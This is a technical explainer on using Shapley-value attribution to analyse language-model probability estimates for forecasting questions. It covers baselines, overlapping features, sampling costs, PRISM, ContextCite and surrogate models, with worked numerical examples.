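Nan and colleagues test a list of features for non-overlap, meaning that no two features contain the same information, and completeness, meaning that together they cover all the information the model needs for its estimate. When the input is a long text, such as a doctor's notes, they ask a language model for the smallest set of aspects that passes both tests. They then use a summary of the text on each aspect as a feature. Summaries are riskier than FeatureSHAP's exact sections because a summary can lose a detail or repeat one that belongs to another feature. An analyst can check for losses by putting all the summaries into one question and comparing the resulting estimate with the original.

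Overlap can reverse a ranking. Suppose a question contains two news reports of the same resignation and a separate report of a split in the cabinet. Either resignation report raises the estimate by 10 points, and the second adds nothing to the first. The cabinet split always adds 6 points. The Shapley values are then:

| Feature | Two resignation reports kept separate | Resignation reports merged |
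|---|---|---|
| First resignation report | +5 | +10 (both reports) |
| Second resignation report | +5 | |
| Cabinet split | +6 | +6 |

The cabinet split ranks first in the middle column, although the resignation matters more. Five reports of the resignation would get only 2 points each, so wider press coverage of an event makes each report of it look less important.

Overlap is easy to miss when one fact appears in several parts of a prompt. The prompt that Bhaskara and colleagues gave their models contains a title, a closing time and an excerpt from the settlement rules, and all three could state the deadline. Deleting it only from the title would then remove almost no information. An analyst can look for overlap by removing two features separately and then together. In the example, removing either resignation report alone doesn't change the estimate, but removing both lowers it by 10 points.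 The same pattern appears when two different facts are each sufficient for a high estimate, so the analyst should read the text before merging the features.

Text that belongs to no feature stays in every query, so it can influence all the SHAP values but has none of its own. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, give an example with FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, whose output they convert to a sentiment score from −1 to 1. They scored the same statement about stable earnings for two companies. "Stable" and "earnings" had SHAP values of 0.38 and 0.36 when the company was Amazon, and 0.52 and 0.61 when it was Coca-Cola. The company's name was not a feature, yet it changed both values. A candidate's name in a forecasting question could have the same effect.

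### What replaces an absent feature

An absent feature can leave a gap in the text, or something else can take its place. For a deadline of five weeks, the main options are:

| Baseline | What the model reads instead | What the deadline's SHAP value compares |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Five weeks with no stated deadline |
| "Unknown" | "Deadline: unknown" | Five weeks with an explicit gap |
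| Reference value | "Within two years" | Five weeks with two years |
| Set of replacements | A deadline drawn from a list | Five weeks with the average over the list |

Deletion, which FeatureSHAP uses, is the simplest way to remove a feature, and it works well if the shortened text still reads normally. Chen and Guo asked a language model which sector a company belongs to, given the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." The probability of "technology" was 24% without "AI" and "lending", 82% with only "AI", 5% with only "lending" and 56% with both. The Shapley values are +54.5 points for "AI" and −22.5 for "lending". All four versions are ordinary English sentences, so there is no obvious reason to distrust the answers.

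Deleting Dave's name, however, leaves a sentence without a subject. The model's output may then change because the text is strange as well as because information is missing. Researchers call this missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) divides existing remedies into using more natural replacements, which can introduce their own distortions, and retraining the model on incomplete inputs. An outsider who can only send queries to a company's server cannot retrain the model.

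The distortions can be large. *OmniTrace* (2026) compares two ways of hiding a random passage of text from a model. Using blank tokens lowered log-probability by 0.03 nats per token. The other method replaced every token in the passage with the same average embedding, and it lowered log-probability by 1.70 nats whichever passage it hid. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. A drop of 1.70 nats divides a token's probability by about 5.5, so attributions computed with the average embedding would mostly measure the damage done by the replacement.

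*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends a special mask token for text and claims that it removes a word's meaning without adding distortions. That may be true for some models, but a model that rarely saw the token in training could react to the token itself, so the claim needs to be tested on each model.

Writing "unknown" keeps the sentence intact but shows the model that something is missing. Nan and colleagues warn that blank fields and entries such as "unknown" or "not provided" bias a language model's judgement. In their example, a model overestimates a person's disease risk only because some information is "unknown". In a forecasting question, "Poll result: unknown" might suggest that nobody has polled the race.

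When Nan and colleagues remove a feature from a table, they fill the gap with the value from a reference instance, an imaginary person with average or typical values. If they remove an age of 79, for example, they give the model 40 instead. The SHAP value then measures the effect of being 79 rather than 40, not the effect of knowing the person's age. When they present the facts as a list in a prompt, they simply leave out the removed ones.

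Chen and Guo also use reference values, and they check that their baseline is neutral. Their baseline sentence about a company that reported a financial statement scores −0.04 for sentiment. Replacing the neutral words with "strong earnings for this quarter" raises the score to 0.94, and "strong" gets 0.95 of the difference while "earnings" gets 0.05. Replacing "strong" with "stable" lowers the score only to 0.87, but "stable" gets 0.57 and "earnings" now gets 0.34, even though "earnings" and its baseline are unchanged. Chen and Guo explain that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable, so the two words produce much of the effect together and share the credit.

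A forecasting question has no obvious equivalent of a neutral sentence. For example, 50% is not a neutral estimate for one of six candidates. Typical values from the questions under study are usually easier to defend.

If no single reference value is convincing, the analyst can average over several. Shapley values are linear, so the result equals the average of the SHAP values computed with each reference value separately. However, averaging can hide an effect. If a five-week deadline raises the estimate by 10 points compared with one week and lowers it by 10 points compared with a year, the average is zero, so the separate values are worth reporting as well.

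### Fields that must change together

Replacing fields that depend on each other can produce contradictory sentences. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a template for the sentence about Dave in which the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun can be replaced with Sarah, Seattle, WA, doctor and Her. If each field changes separately, some queries place Palm Coast in Washington State or describe Sarah's interests as "his". The model's response to such a sentence may reflect the contradiction more than the missing fact.

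Captum lets the analyst group fields, so that the name always changes with the pronoun and the city with the state. Its tutorial uses matched pairs, such as Rachel with "her" and Boston with MA. Grouping reduces the five features to three, and the number of coalitions from 32 to 8. It also prevents the analyst from separating the effect of the name from that of the pronoun, but few people would want to separate them.

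Forecasting questions have many such pairs. A question that says a party leads the polls may also say that its rival trails, and one that gives a deadline may also give the number of weeks left. A program that fills in a template may not account for these links, so it is sensible to read sample prompts from every type of coalition before paying for thousands of queries.

### A distant deadline instead of no deadline

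In the original example of the opposition leader, an absent deadline was simply deleted from the question. That leaves the event itself unclear, because the model has to guess whether the question concerns the next month or the rest of her career. Suppose the analyst instead replaces the five-week deadline with one two years away. The two answers with the near deadline stay the same and the other two rise:

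| Features in the question | Deadline deleted when absent | Distant deadline when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 55% |
| Poll lead only | 70% | 85% |
| Near deadline only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |
| **SHAP value of the poll lead** | **+35** | **+35** |
| **SHAP value of the near deadline** | **−15** | **−30** |

With the distant deadline as baseline, the near deadline lowers the estimate by 35 points when added before the poll lead and by 25 when added after it, for an average of −30. The poll lead's value stays at +35 because the new baseline raises the estimate by 15 points whether or not the poll lead is included. That equal increase is a coincidence of these numbers and does not hold in log-odds, where the poll lead's value rises from +1.52 to +1.66 and the deadline's falls from −0.71 to −1.46.

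The −15 compares five weeks with whatever period the model assumes, and the −30 compares five weeks with two years, so neither is the true effect of the deadline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest choosing the baseline by what the reader can do with the explanation. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so the baseline can keep the applicant's real age and change only things like education, in which case age gets no credit. A campaign manager can't move the deadline either. If every query keeps the five-week deadline, the deadline gets zero and the poll lead gets +40, the change from 20% to 60%.

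The choice of baseline can matter more than rationale framing. When the prompt in the original example first asked for reasons against the event, the deadline's value moved from −15 to −22.5, half as far as the change of baseline moves it here. A comparison of framings therefore needs the same features and the same baseline under each. Chen and Guo prove that if a feature raises one model's output at least as much as another's in every context, its SHAP value is at least as large for the first model. The same reasoning applies to one model under two prompts. They also show that this guarantee does not hold for two different features in two different models, such as the poll lead in one and the deadline in the other.

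### Correlated features

When an analyst replaces an absent feature with a value drawn from a dataset, it matters whether the draw depends on the features that are present. Suppose that in a set of election questions, parties that lead the polls also tend to have large donations. If a question mentions a poll lead and the donation information is absent, the analyst could draw the replacement from all the questions or only from those with a poll lead.

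Conditional SHAP uses only the matching cases, while interventional SHAP (also called marginal) uses all of them. For a coalition S, the two values are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here f is the model, x_S holds the actual values of the features that are present, and the second argument holds random values for the others. If the features are independent, the two formulas give the same result.

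Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. For a case where both are 1, the values are:

| Features present | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
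| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of the first** | **1/4** | **1/2** |
| **SHAP value of the second** | **1/4** | **0** |

If a model uses only the first of two inputs, but knowing the second reveals the first, conditional SHAP gives half of the credit to the second. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but used the interventional one in practice as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional formula is the correct one, because the model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, and setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged.

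They support the argument with simulations on linear models, where interventional SHAP values have much smaller errors than conditional ones. But they define a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional SHAP computes for a linear model. The simulations show how much the two methods can differ, but the case for preferring one depends on the causal argument.

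Sundararajan and Najmi find the same problem in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression. The model uses only three of its ten features, but conditional SHAP also credits the other seven. Rare values cause another problem because if each of a question's feature values occurs nowhere else in the dataset, any one of them identifies the question, and all features get equal credit. With an estimate of 60%, an average of 40% and ten features, each would get 2 points, regardless of how the model uses them. Grouping similar values avoids this, but the results then depend on how similar values must be to be grouped.

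The Shapley axioms can't determine what counts as removing a feature, since they apply to whatever v(S) the analyst has chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi also find a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof that the Shapley value is the only method with three particular properties. A method that adds the features in one fixed order has all three, so the proof needs symmetry as an extra condition.

Interventional SHAP can create combinations that never occur, like Palm Coast in Washington State. It still seems the better choice for learning which features a language model responds to, provided that fields which can't sensibly vary alone are grouped into one feature.

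Deleting a feature can produce the conditional pattern without any dataset, because a language model can infer the missing fact from those that remain. Suppose a model's estimate is 50% with no information and 80% given a report of a poll lead. It is also 80% given only a report of large donations, from which the model infers that the party is ahead, and 80% given both reports. Each report gets +15 points. Now suppose that each missing report is replaced with a baseline statement that the polls are level or that donations are ordinary. The model no longer has to infer the state of the polls, so large donations alone leave the estimate at 50%. The poll lead gets +30 points and the donations get zero. Deletion shows how the model handles incomplete news, while replacement shows which facts it uses when it has them all.

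### How the output scale changes a ranking

The choice between percentage points and log-odds can also reverse a ranking. If a poll lead raises one estimate from 50% to 60% and a leaked letter raises another from 2% to 8%, the poll lead ranks higher in percentage points (10 against 6) but lower in log-odds (0.41 against 1.45).

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives the general reason, for a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of its features. A feature's SHAP value in log-odds depends only on that feature's own value and average, but in probability it also depends on the other features' values, which determine how far the estimate can move. The problem is worse if the analyst explains a yes-or-no verdict instead of a probability. Two nearly identical questions with estimates of 49% and 51% can then have very different SHAP values, because the estimates fall on opposite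 sides of the cut-off.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that the order of the most important features in a global ranking differs between log-odds and probability. The probability values there are rescaled log-odds values. With a single baseline, rescaling multiplies all the values for one prediction by the same number, so it can't change their order within that prediction, but it does change how much each prediction counts in the global average. Features that matter for very unlikely or very likely events rank higher on the log-odds scale, while features that matter for events with probabilities near 50% rank higher on the probability scale.

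## Computing attributions by querying the model with features removed

Once the analyst has chosen the features, the baseline and the output scale, the Shapley formula needs only the model's estimate for each coalition. In direct attribution, the analyst gets these estimates from the language model itself, in five steps:

1. List the coalitions to query, either all of them or a random sample.
2. Write a prompt for each coalition, with the baseline in place of every absent feature and the same rationale framing throughout.
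3. Send each prompt several times and record the estimates.
4. Average the repeats for each coalition, and convert the averages to log-odds if that is the chosen scale.
5. For each feature, take the difference between the estimates with and without it in every coalition it can join, and average these differences with the Shapley weights.

The order in which the Shapley calculation adds features doesn't have to match their order in the prompt. The poll lead can come before the deadline in every prompt, even when the calculation adds it second. Keeping the prompt order fixed is safer, because a model may respond differently to the same facts in a different order, and one coalition would then have two estimates.

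Averaging the probabilities before converting them to log-odds also matters. If two calls return 50% and 90%, their average is 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds, but the average of their log-odds is 1.10, which corresponds to 75%. A single answer of 100% would make the average of the log-odds infinite.

### How many calls it takes

A question with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, each needing its own prompt. Ten features therefore require 1,024 prompts, or 5,120 calls at five calls per prompt, and each additional feature doubles both numbers. Prompts that ask for a rationale take more compute because the model writes more text in every call.

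Permutation sampling avoids this growth. The analyst draws a random order of the features, starts with the stripped question, adds the features one at a time and records each change in the estimate. In the example of the opposition leader, adding the poll lead first raises the estimate by 30 points, and then adding the deadline lowers it by 10. Each feature's average change over many random orders approaches its Shapley value. All orders share the stripped question and the full question, so 50 orders of ten features take at most 452 prompts.

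The result's sampling error depends on how much a feature's effect varies between orders. If the effect has a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over 50 orders has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

Random variation in the answers adds noise of its own, even when the analyst queries all the coalitions, and a few coalitions account for most of it. With ten features, the difference that a feature makes to the stripped question has a weight of 1/10, while the difference it makes to one particular set of four other features has a weight of 1/1,260. If all answers are equally noisy, about 86% of the variance in a feature's Shapley value comes from just four coalitions: the stripped question, the full question, the feature alone, and the full question without the feature. For all ten features together, there are only 22 coalitions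 of these kinds, so repeat calls do the most good there. If single answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, the options are:

| Calls | Total | Standard deviation of each SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| One per coalition | 1,024 | 1.1 points |
| Five for each of the 22, one for the rest | 1,112 | 0.6 points |
| Five per coalition | 5,120 | 0.5 points |

Whether 0.6 points is good enough depends on how close together the features are in the ranking.

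### Stored answers and cheaper approximations

Naudot and colleagues compare four versions of the calculation. The standard version queries the model every time a coalition appears in the formula, while the cached version stores the first answer and reuses it. Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time from the full question. The sliding window computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring features while the rest of the question stays in place, then moves along by one feature. Each feature's attribution is its average value over the windows that contain it.

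| Version | Calls for ten features | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three features | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

The guarantees in the last two columns are limited, because Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that they prove symmetry and the null-player property only for the answers the model happened to return. If the model ignores a feature but returns 60% on one call and 62% on the next, the feature still gets a small nonzero value.

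Caching restores efficiency for a similarly limited reason. Suppose an analyst runs the cached version twice on the question about the opposition leader, with one call per coalition:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 40% | 44% |
| Poll lead only | 70% | 66% |
| Near deadline only | 20% | 23% |
| Both | 60% | 63% |
| **SHAP value of the poll lead** | **+35** | **+31** |
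| **SHAP value of the deadline** | **−15** | **−12** |
| **Sum** | **+20** | **+19** |

The values add up exactly in each run because the stored answers cancel, but the poll lead's value still changes by 4 points from run to run. If the stored answer for the poll lead alone is 4 points too high, the poll lead gets 2 points too many and the deadline 2 too few, so the sum doesn't change. A correct sum therefore shows that the arithmetic is right, but it can't be used to detect noise in the stored answers.

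Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use. They also point out that averaging several answers makes the values steadier but does not restore efficiency. That is true if the analyst draws a new batch of answers each time a coalition comes up, but storing one average per coalition makes the values steadier and also restores efficiency.

The sliding window takes little compute, but its results depend on where a feature appears in the text. Suppose that a deadline and a poll lead follow the two redundant reports of a resignation, which each have a Shapley value of +5. With a window of two features, the first report appears only in the window with the second, and it gets +5. The second report also appears in a window with the deadline. The first report is always present there, so the second contributes nothing and its average is only +2.5. If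 the two reports were at opposite ends of the question, both would get zero.

Naudot and colleagues prove the same point with an abstract game of four features, a to d. The coalitions {a, b} and {b, c} are each worth 1, all four features together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Features a and c are interchangeable, yet their reported values are 1/2 and 1/4. These figures treat the features outside the window as absent, although the published algorithm keeps them present. Under that algorithm, a and c still get different values, 1 and 3/4, and the four values sum to 3.25 instead of 2.

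Naudot and colleagues then tested the versions on lists of symptoms, treating each symptom as a feature. GPT-4.1 mini named the most likely disease, and each coalition was scored by how similar in meaning its answer was to the answer for the full list. The cached version agreed most consistently with the standard one, the agreement of leave-one-out varied with the number of symptoms, and the version with a window of three fell in between. As the number of symptoms rose from four to ten, the running time of the standard and cached versions grew exponentially, while that of the other two grew roughly linearly. They conclude that a small window may be a worthwhile compromise.

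That seems optimistic for forecasting questions. The standard version served as the reference, but it is noisy, so its agreement with the cached version mostly measures how much two runs of the same calculation differ. Leave-one-out and small windows also fail when a question repeats a fact in several places. With eight or fewer features, the cached version needs at most 256 prompts, so there is little reason to use anything else. With more features, permutation sampling is probably the better way to save calls, since it approaches the true Shapley values as the number of sampled orders grows.

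### Rebuilding a probability from its parts

Nan and colleagues call their method of adding up log-odds contributions into a new estimate PRISM (Probability Reconstruction via Shapley Measures). Each prompt contains both cases, with and without the fact in question. They argue that a model's single estimates may be inexact but that it judges the relation between two cases well. For each fact, PRISM draws several random orders and takes the facts that come before it as the shared background. The new estimate is

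$$p = \sigma\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

Here σ converts log-odds back to a probability, and φ₀ is the log-odds of a starting probability, such as the average risk in the population. For tabular data, a faster version puts ten pairs of cases in one query.

One case in the stroke data is an 82-year-old woman. Compared with a typical 40-year-old, her hypertension contributes +1.64, her age +1.17, smoking +0.85, heart disease +0.66 and her sex −0.08. These sum to 4.24, so with a starting probability of 1%, PRISM gives her a 41% risk of stroke. She did have a stroke. But when Nan and colleagues asked a model for the starting probability, the model gave 0.1%, which lowers her estimated risk to 6.5% with the same contributions.

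Their main measure of accuracy doesn't depend on this choice. It is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A different starting probability moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. Nan and colleagues tested 300 cases from each of four public datasets, half with the outcome and half without, and 200 sets of hospital discharge notes. The table compares PRISM with the average of five direct estimates, one of the strongest alternatives:

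| Outcome | GPT-4.1 mini, direct | GPT-4.1 mini, PRISM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.819 | 0.851 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| Heart disease | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| Stroke | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Loan default | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.529 | 0.654 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.641 | 0.630 | 0.672 | 0.659 |

PRISM did better in six of the ten comparisons. Its standard errors on the first four outcomes were between 0.02 and 0.03, so most of the gaps could be chance. The clear exception was loan default with Gemini, where the direct estimates were barely better than guessing. Even there, Gemini reached 0.626 when the prompt included 20 solved examples. The paper claims consistently higher performance on the hospital notes, but the direct estimates had a higher AUROC than PRISM for both models. PRISM's advantage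 there was on F1, which depends on a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

The other alternatives were verbal ratings from "very unlikely" to "very likely", a method that also asks for the probability that the event will not happen, and BIRD, which combines separate judgements about each fact in a Bayesian network. PRISM had a higher AUROC than BIRD on all four datasets with both models. It also sorted 61.3% of wines correctly into three classes, compared with 45.3% for a majority vote over ten direct answers. Nan and colleagues also tested it on apple prices and ten football matches, but these samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

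No experiment puts the two cases in separate prompts, so it is unclear how much the pairing helps. PRISM's extra computation could explain some of the gains. With ten facts and ten pairs for each, it uses 200 ratings per person, while the direct method in the table uses five. The tests show that the values depend on context. In the loan data, an income above $120,000 lowers the log-odds of default by 0.65 on average when the loan is over $30,000, but by only 0.26 when it is under $10,000.

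Another difficulty is that the formulas use probabilities, but PRISM prompts the model for a whole-number score from 1 to 10. If each point stands for 10 percentage points, moving from 4 to 5 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and moving from 1 to 2 adds 0.81. An effect smaller than one step shows up only if it changes the score in some of the pairs.

### What PRISM's values explain

PRISM's values add up to the rebuilt probability by construction, but the model's direct answer can be quite different. Before a match between Manchester City and Tottenham, GPT-5 mini directly gave City a 65% chance of winning at home. PRISM's contributions were:

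| Feature | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Squad quality | +0.47 |
| Recent form | +0.15 |
| External conditions | 0.00 |
| Past meetings | −0.41 |
| Injuries and fitness | −0.45 |
| **Sum** | **−0.24** |

The sum corresponds to 44%, which implies a starting probability of 50%. Using these values to explain the 65% would suggest that the facts counted against City on balance, even though 65% makes City the favourite. Nan and colleagues suggest that direct estimates rely on an overall impression that the stronger team will win. The starting probability may be a simpler explanation for much of the gap between 44% and 65%. Both teams' names and City's home advantage appear in every prompt, so their effects cancel when one estimate is subtracted from another, and starting at 50% leaves them out of the total too. City lost the match, but one result can't show which estimate was better.

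Pairing creates a second problem, because the rating of a case may depend on the case beside it. Suppose that in the case with only the poll lead, the model gives the opposition leader 70% when the other case has neither feature but 65% when it has both, and the remaining estimates are as before. The poll lead's value is still +35 points, but the deadline now lowers the estimate by only 5 points when added second, so its value changes from −15 to −12.5. The values sum to 22.5 points, although the estimate rises by only 20. More samples would not remove the discrepancy, because the model's answer depends on the comparison.

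The prompts for apple prices and football matches make such an effect more likely. In them, the model gives a score, receives a new fact, and is told to repeat the original score unless the fact directly influences it. The model therefore gives its second score just after writing its first, under an instruction that favours no change. This setup is itself a framing choice, and it could well suppress small effects.

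The sum can also be wrong for a deterministic model, because PRISM draws the backgrounds for each feature separately. If it draws only the case where the poll lead comes first when estimating the poll lead's value, and only the case where the deadline comes first when estimating the deadline's, the values are +30 and −20, which sum to 10 instead of 20. This error shrinks with more samples, and using the same random orders for all the features avoids it.

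PRISM is a reasonable choice for getting a forecast broken into visible parts. To explain the estimate a model gives in ordinary use, however, an analyst should ask about each coalition in a separate prompt that keeps the original question's wording.

### Fitting a line to the coalitions

A regression can also estimate Shapley values. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) attributes a model's output to 100 adjectives in its prompts, which would take 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions to do exactly. It instead uses KernelSHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee, which queries a sample of coalitions and fits an equation with one coefficient per feature:

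$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. For the coefficients to be estimates of the Shapley values, the regression has to give each coalition S the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the question with all features removed and for the full question, so the linear fit must match both estimates exactly. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

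*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler regression to find which sentences of a source text led a model to write a particular statement. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability that the model would still generate the same statement, converts that probability to log-odds and fits a linear model. The fit uses LASSO, which penalises large coefficients and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. This suits long documents because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 queries were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 plus the original query.

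The ContextCite paper tested the method with two small open models on two question-answering datasets and a set of news articles to summarise. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. When an attacker had planted an instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

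ContextCite's scores are not Shapley values, however, because it samples all coalitions with equal probability and gives them equal weight. If it sampled every coalition and used no LASSO penalty, a sentence's score would be the plain average of the changes in the estimate from adding that sentence. Five redundant reports of a resignation that together raise the estimate by 10 points have Shapley values of +2 each. But a report changes the estimate only when the other four are all absent, which happens in one of 16 coalitions, so the plain average is about +0.6. The five scores sum to only about 3 points, and the penalty could easily reduce them all to zero.

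ContextCite also explains a different output, the probability of a fixed piece of text. Removing a sentence could change that probability by making the model phrase its answer differently, even if its forecast stays the same. The same regression would work on the log-odds of stated estimates, although random variation in the answers would add noise to the fit. The method seems most useful for questions that come with many pages of news. For eight hand-picked features, the exact calculation is feasible, and the regression's penalty may erase small but real effects.

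Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a test that works for any additive explanation. They add up the scores of the sentences present in new random coalitions and check whether these sums rank the model's outputs correctly. In the opposition leader example, the SHAP values predict 40 + 35 = 75% for the poll lead alone and 25% for the deadline alone, while the model's answers were 70% and 20%. The order is right, and the 5-point errors come from the interaction between the two features. Large errors in this test would mean that a list of separate contributions describes the model's estimates poorly.

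### Earlier attributions to single words

Most of the early work on language models attributed the probability of an output token to the tokens or words of the prompt. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) limits computation by sampling only 2p + 1 coalitions for p tokens, or 401 for a 200-token prompt. *TokenSHAP* (2024) also samples coalitions at random, and reports better agreement with human judgement than existing methods. Naudot and colleagues object that its random sampling makes the results unstable. In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues reduce the time for token-level explanations of long documents from hours to minutes.

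In *CBEval*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) use word-level Shapley values to study framing. They asked GPT-4o to choose between stocks A and B. When told that stock B made a profit 70% of the time, the model strongly preferred it, and "B" and "70%" had the highest values. With B described as making a loss 30% of the time instead, the model's preference shifted against it, and "loss" had a large negative value. To limit the number of queries, Shaikh and colleagues kept some words in every coalition, so those words have no Shapley values.

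In the best-known type of example from Shaikh and colleagues, a prompt asks how many jellybeans are in a hidden jar, adds that a friend guesses 750, and offers four options from 50 to 1,200. The models they tested chose 800. The number 750 had the second-highest Shapley value, after the option "800" itself, and they take this as evidence of anchoring. The value shows that the friend's guess influenced the answer, but not that the influence was a mistake, because the guess was the only information about the jar and a sensible person might also have used it.

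A second prompt asks how many times the letter "r" appears in "barrier". The models incorrectly answered 2, but when the prompt added that a friend insisted on 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave the correct answer, 3. The 4 again had the second-highest Shapley value. Shaikh and colleagues call this anchoring too, but also suggest that the friend's claim made the models reconsider. The Shapley value fits both explanations because it measures how much a word matters, not how the model uses it.

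These calculations need token probabilities, which Shaikh and colleagues could not get for Claude, Gemini or Mistral Large. Stated estimates avoid that problem because the model only has to return a number. Using words as features brings a different risk, because words with little information can have a large effect on a model's decision. An earlier Shapley study called this "token noise". Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that their models' preferences were too strong for it to matter much. In a forecasting study, a high Shapley value for a word like "the" would be a useful sign that the model is responding to the wording. An analyst who uses whole facts as features would miss that sign and would have to test rewordings separately.

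The specific biases reported in *CBEval* may not carry over to current models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments originally designed for people on several model families. In preference tasks, responses became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced.

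## Ranking question features over many forecasts with a surrogate model

Direct attribution explains the estimate for one question at a time, using facts that other questions may not contain. For example, a poll lead can have a SHAP value in a question about an election but not in one about rainfall. To find out what drives a model's estimates over a thousand questions, an analyst needs features that every question has, such as its topic or the time left until its deadline. The analyst then fits a surrogate model to predict the estimates from these features and computes the surrogate's SHAP values.

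Using a surrogate takes far fewer language-model calls than direct attribution. With eight features and five calls per coalition, direct attribution needs 1,280 calls per question, or 1.28 million for a thousand questions. The surrogate method needs only 5,000, five for each full question, because the surrogate handles all the coalition queries. However, the SHAP values then explain the surrogate's predictions, so they are informative about the language model only if those predictions match its estimates.

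### From a set of questions to a ranking

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Code every question on the same list of features.
2. Ask the language model each question several times under one rationale framing, and average the estimates.
3. Set aside about a fifth of the questions.
4. Fit the surrogate to the rest.
5. Compare its predictions with the language model's estimates on the questions set aside.
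6. If the fit is good enough, compute the surrogate's SHAP values for every question.
7. Average the absolute values for each feature and rank the features.

The coding needs care, because a poor code can hide a real effect:

| Feature | Possible code | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | One category from a fixed list | Some questions fit two categories |
| Horizon | Logarithm of the days until the deadline | Some questions have no deadline |
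| Length | Number of words | Longer questions also contain more facts |
| Base rate | The frequency of similar events, if the question gives one | A yes-or-no code hides its direction |
| Wording | Whether "yes" means a change or the status quo | The status quo is often the likelier outcome |

Suppose half the base rates in a question set are low and lower the estimate by 20 points, while the other half are high and raise it by 20. A feature that records only whether a question gives a base rate would then have an average effect of zero, so a linear surrogate would assign it no importance even though the language model relies heavily on base rates. Recording the base rate's value instead avoids this problem.

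Wording causes a different problem when the set includes reversed versions of the same question. A model that gives 70% to "Will the bill pass?" and 30% to "Will the bill fail?" is consistent. The analyst should subtract the second answer from 100% before fitting the surrogate, or it will show a 40-point effect of wording.

The surrogate is usually a regression, which gives each feature a coefficient, or a set of boosted trees. Boosted trees are small decision trees fitted in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. They can capture curves and interactions that a plain regression misses, but they need more data and fit noise more easily. Either way, related questions should all go in the fitting set or all in the test set. If two questions about the same election are divided between the sets, the surrogate can score well by fitting details specific to that election.

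To study rationale framing, the analyst can ask every question under two framings and fit one regression to all the answers:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \gamma F + \sum_j \delta_j x_j F$$

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j minus its average, and F is 0 under the original framing and 1 under the other. The coefficient γ is the average shift in log-odds, and δⱼ is the change in feature j's coefficient. Without the δ terms, the model would force the framing to shift every estimate by the same amount in log-odds, so the regression could not detect a change in the ranking of features.

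### How good the fit has to be

The usual measure of fit is the share of variation in the estimates that the surrogate predicts on held-out questions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}$$

In this formula, pᵢ is the language model's estimate for question i, p̂ᵢ is the surrogate's prediction, and p̄ is the average estimate. The value is 1 if the surrogate predicts every estimate exactly and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average every time.

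Random variation in the answers limits how high R² can go. If the model's underlying estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 10, even a perfect surrogate reaches only 400/(400 + 100) = 0.80 on single answers. With averages of five answers, the limit rises to 0.95. An R² of 0.75 is therefore excellent for single answers but only fairly good for five-answer averages.

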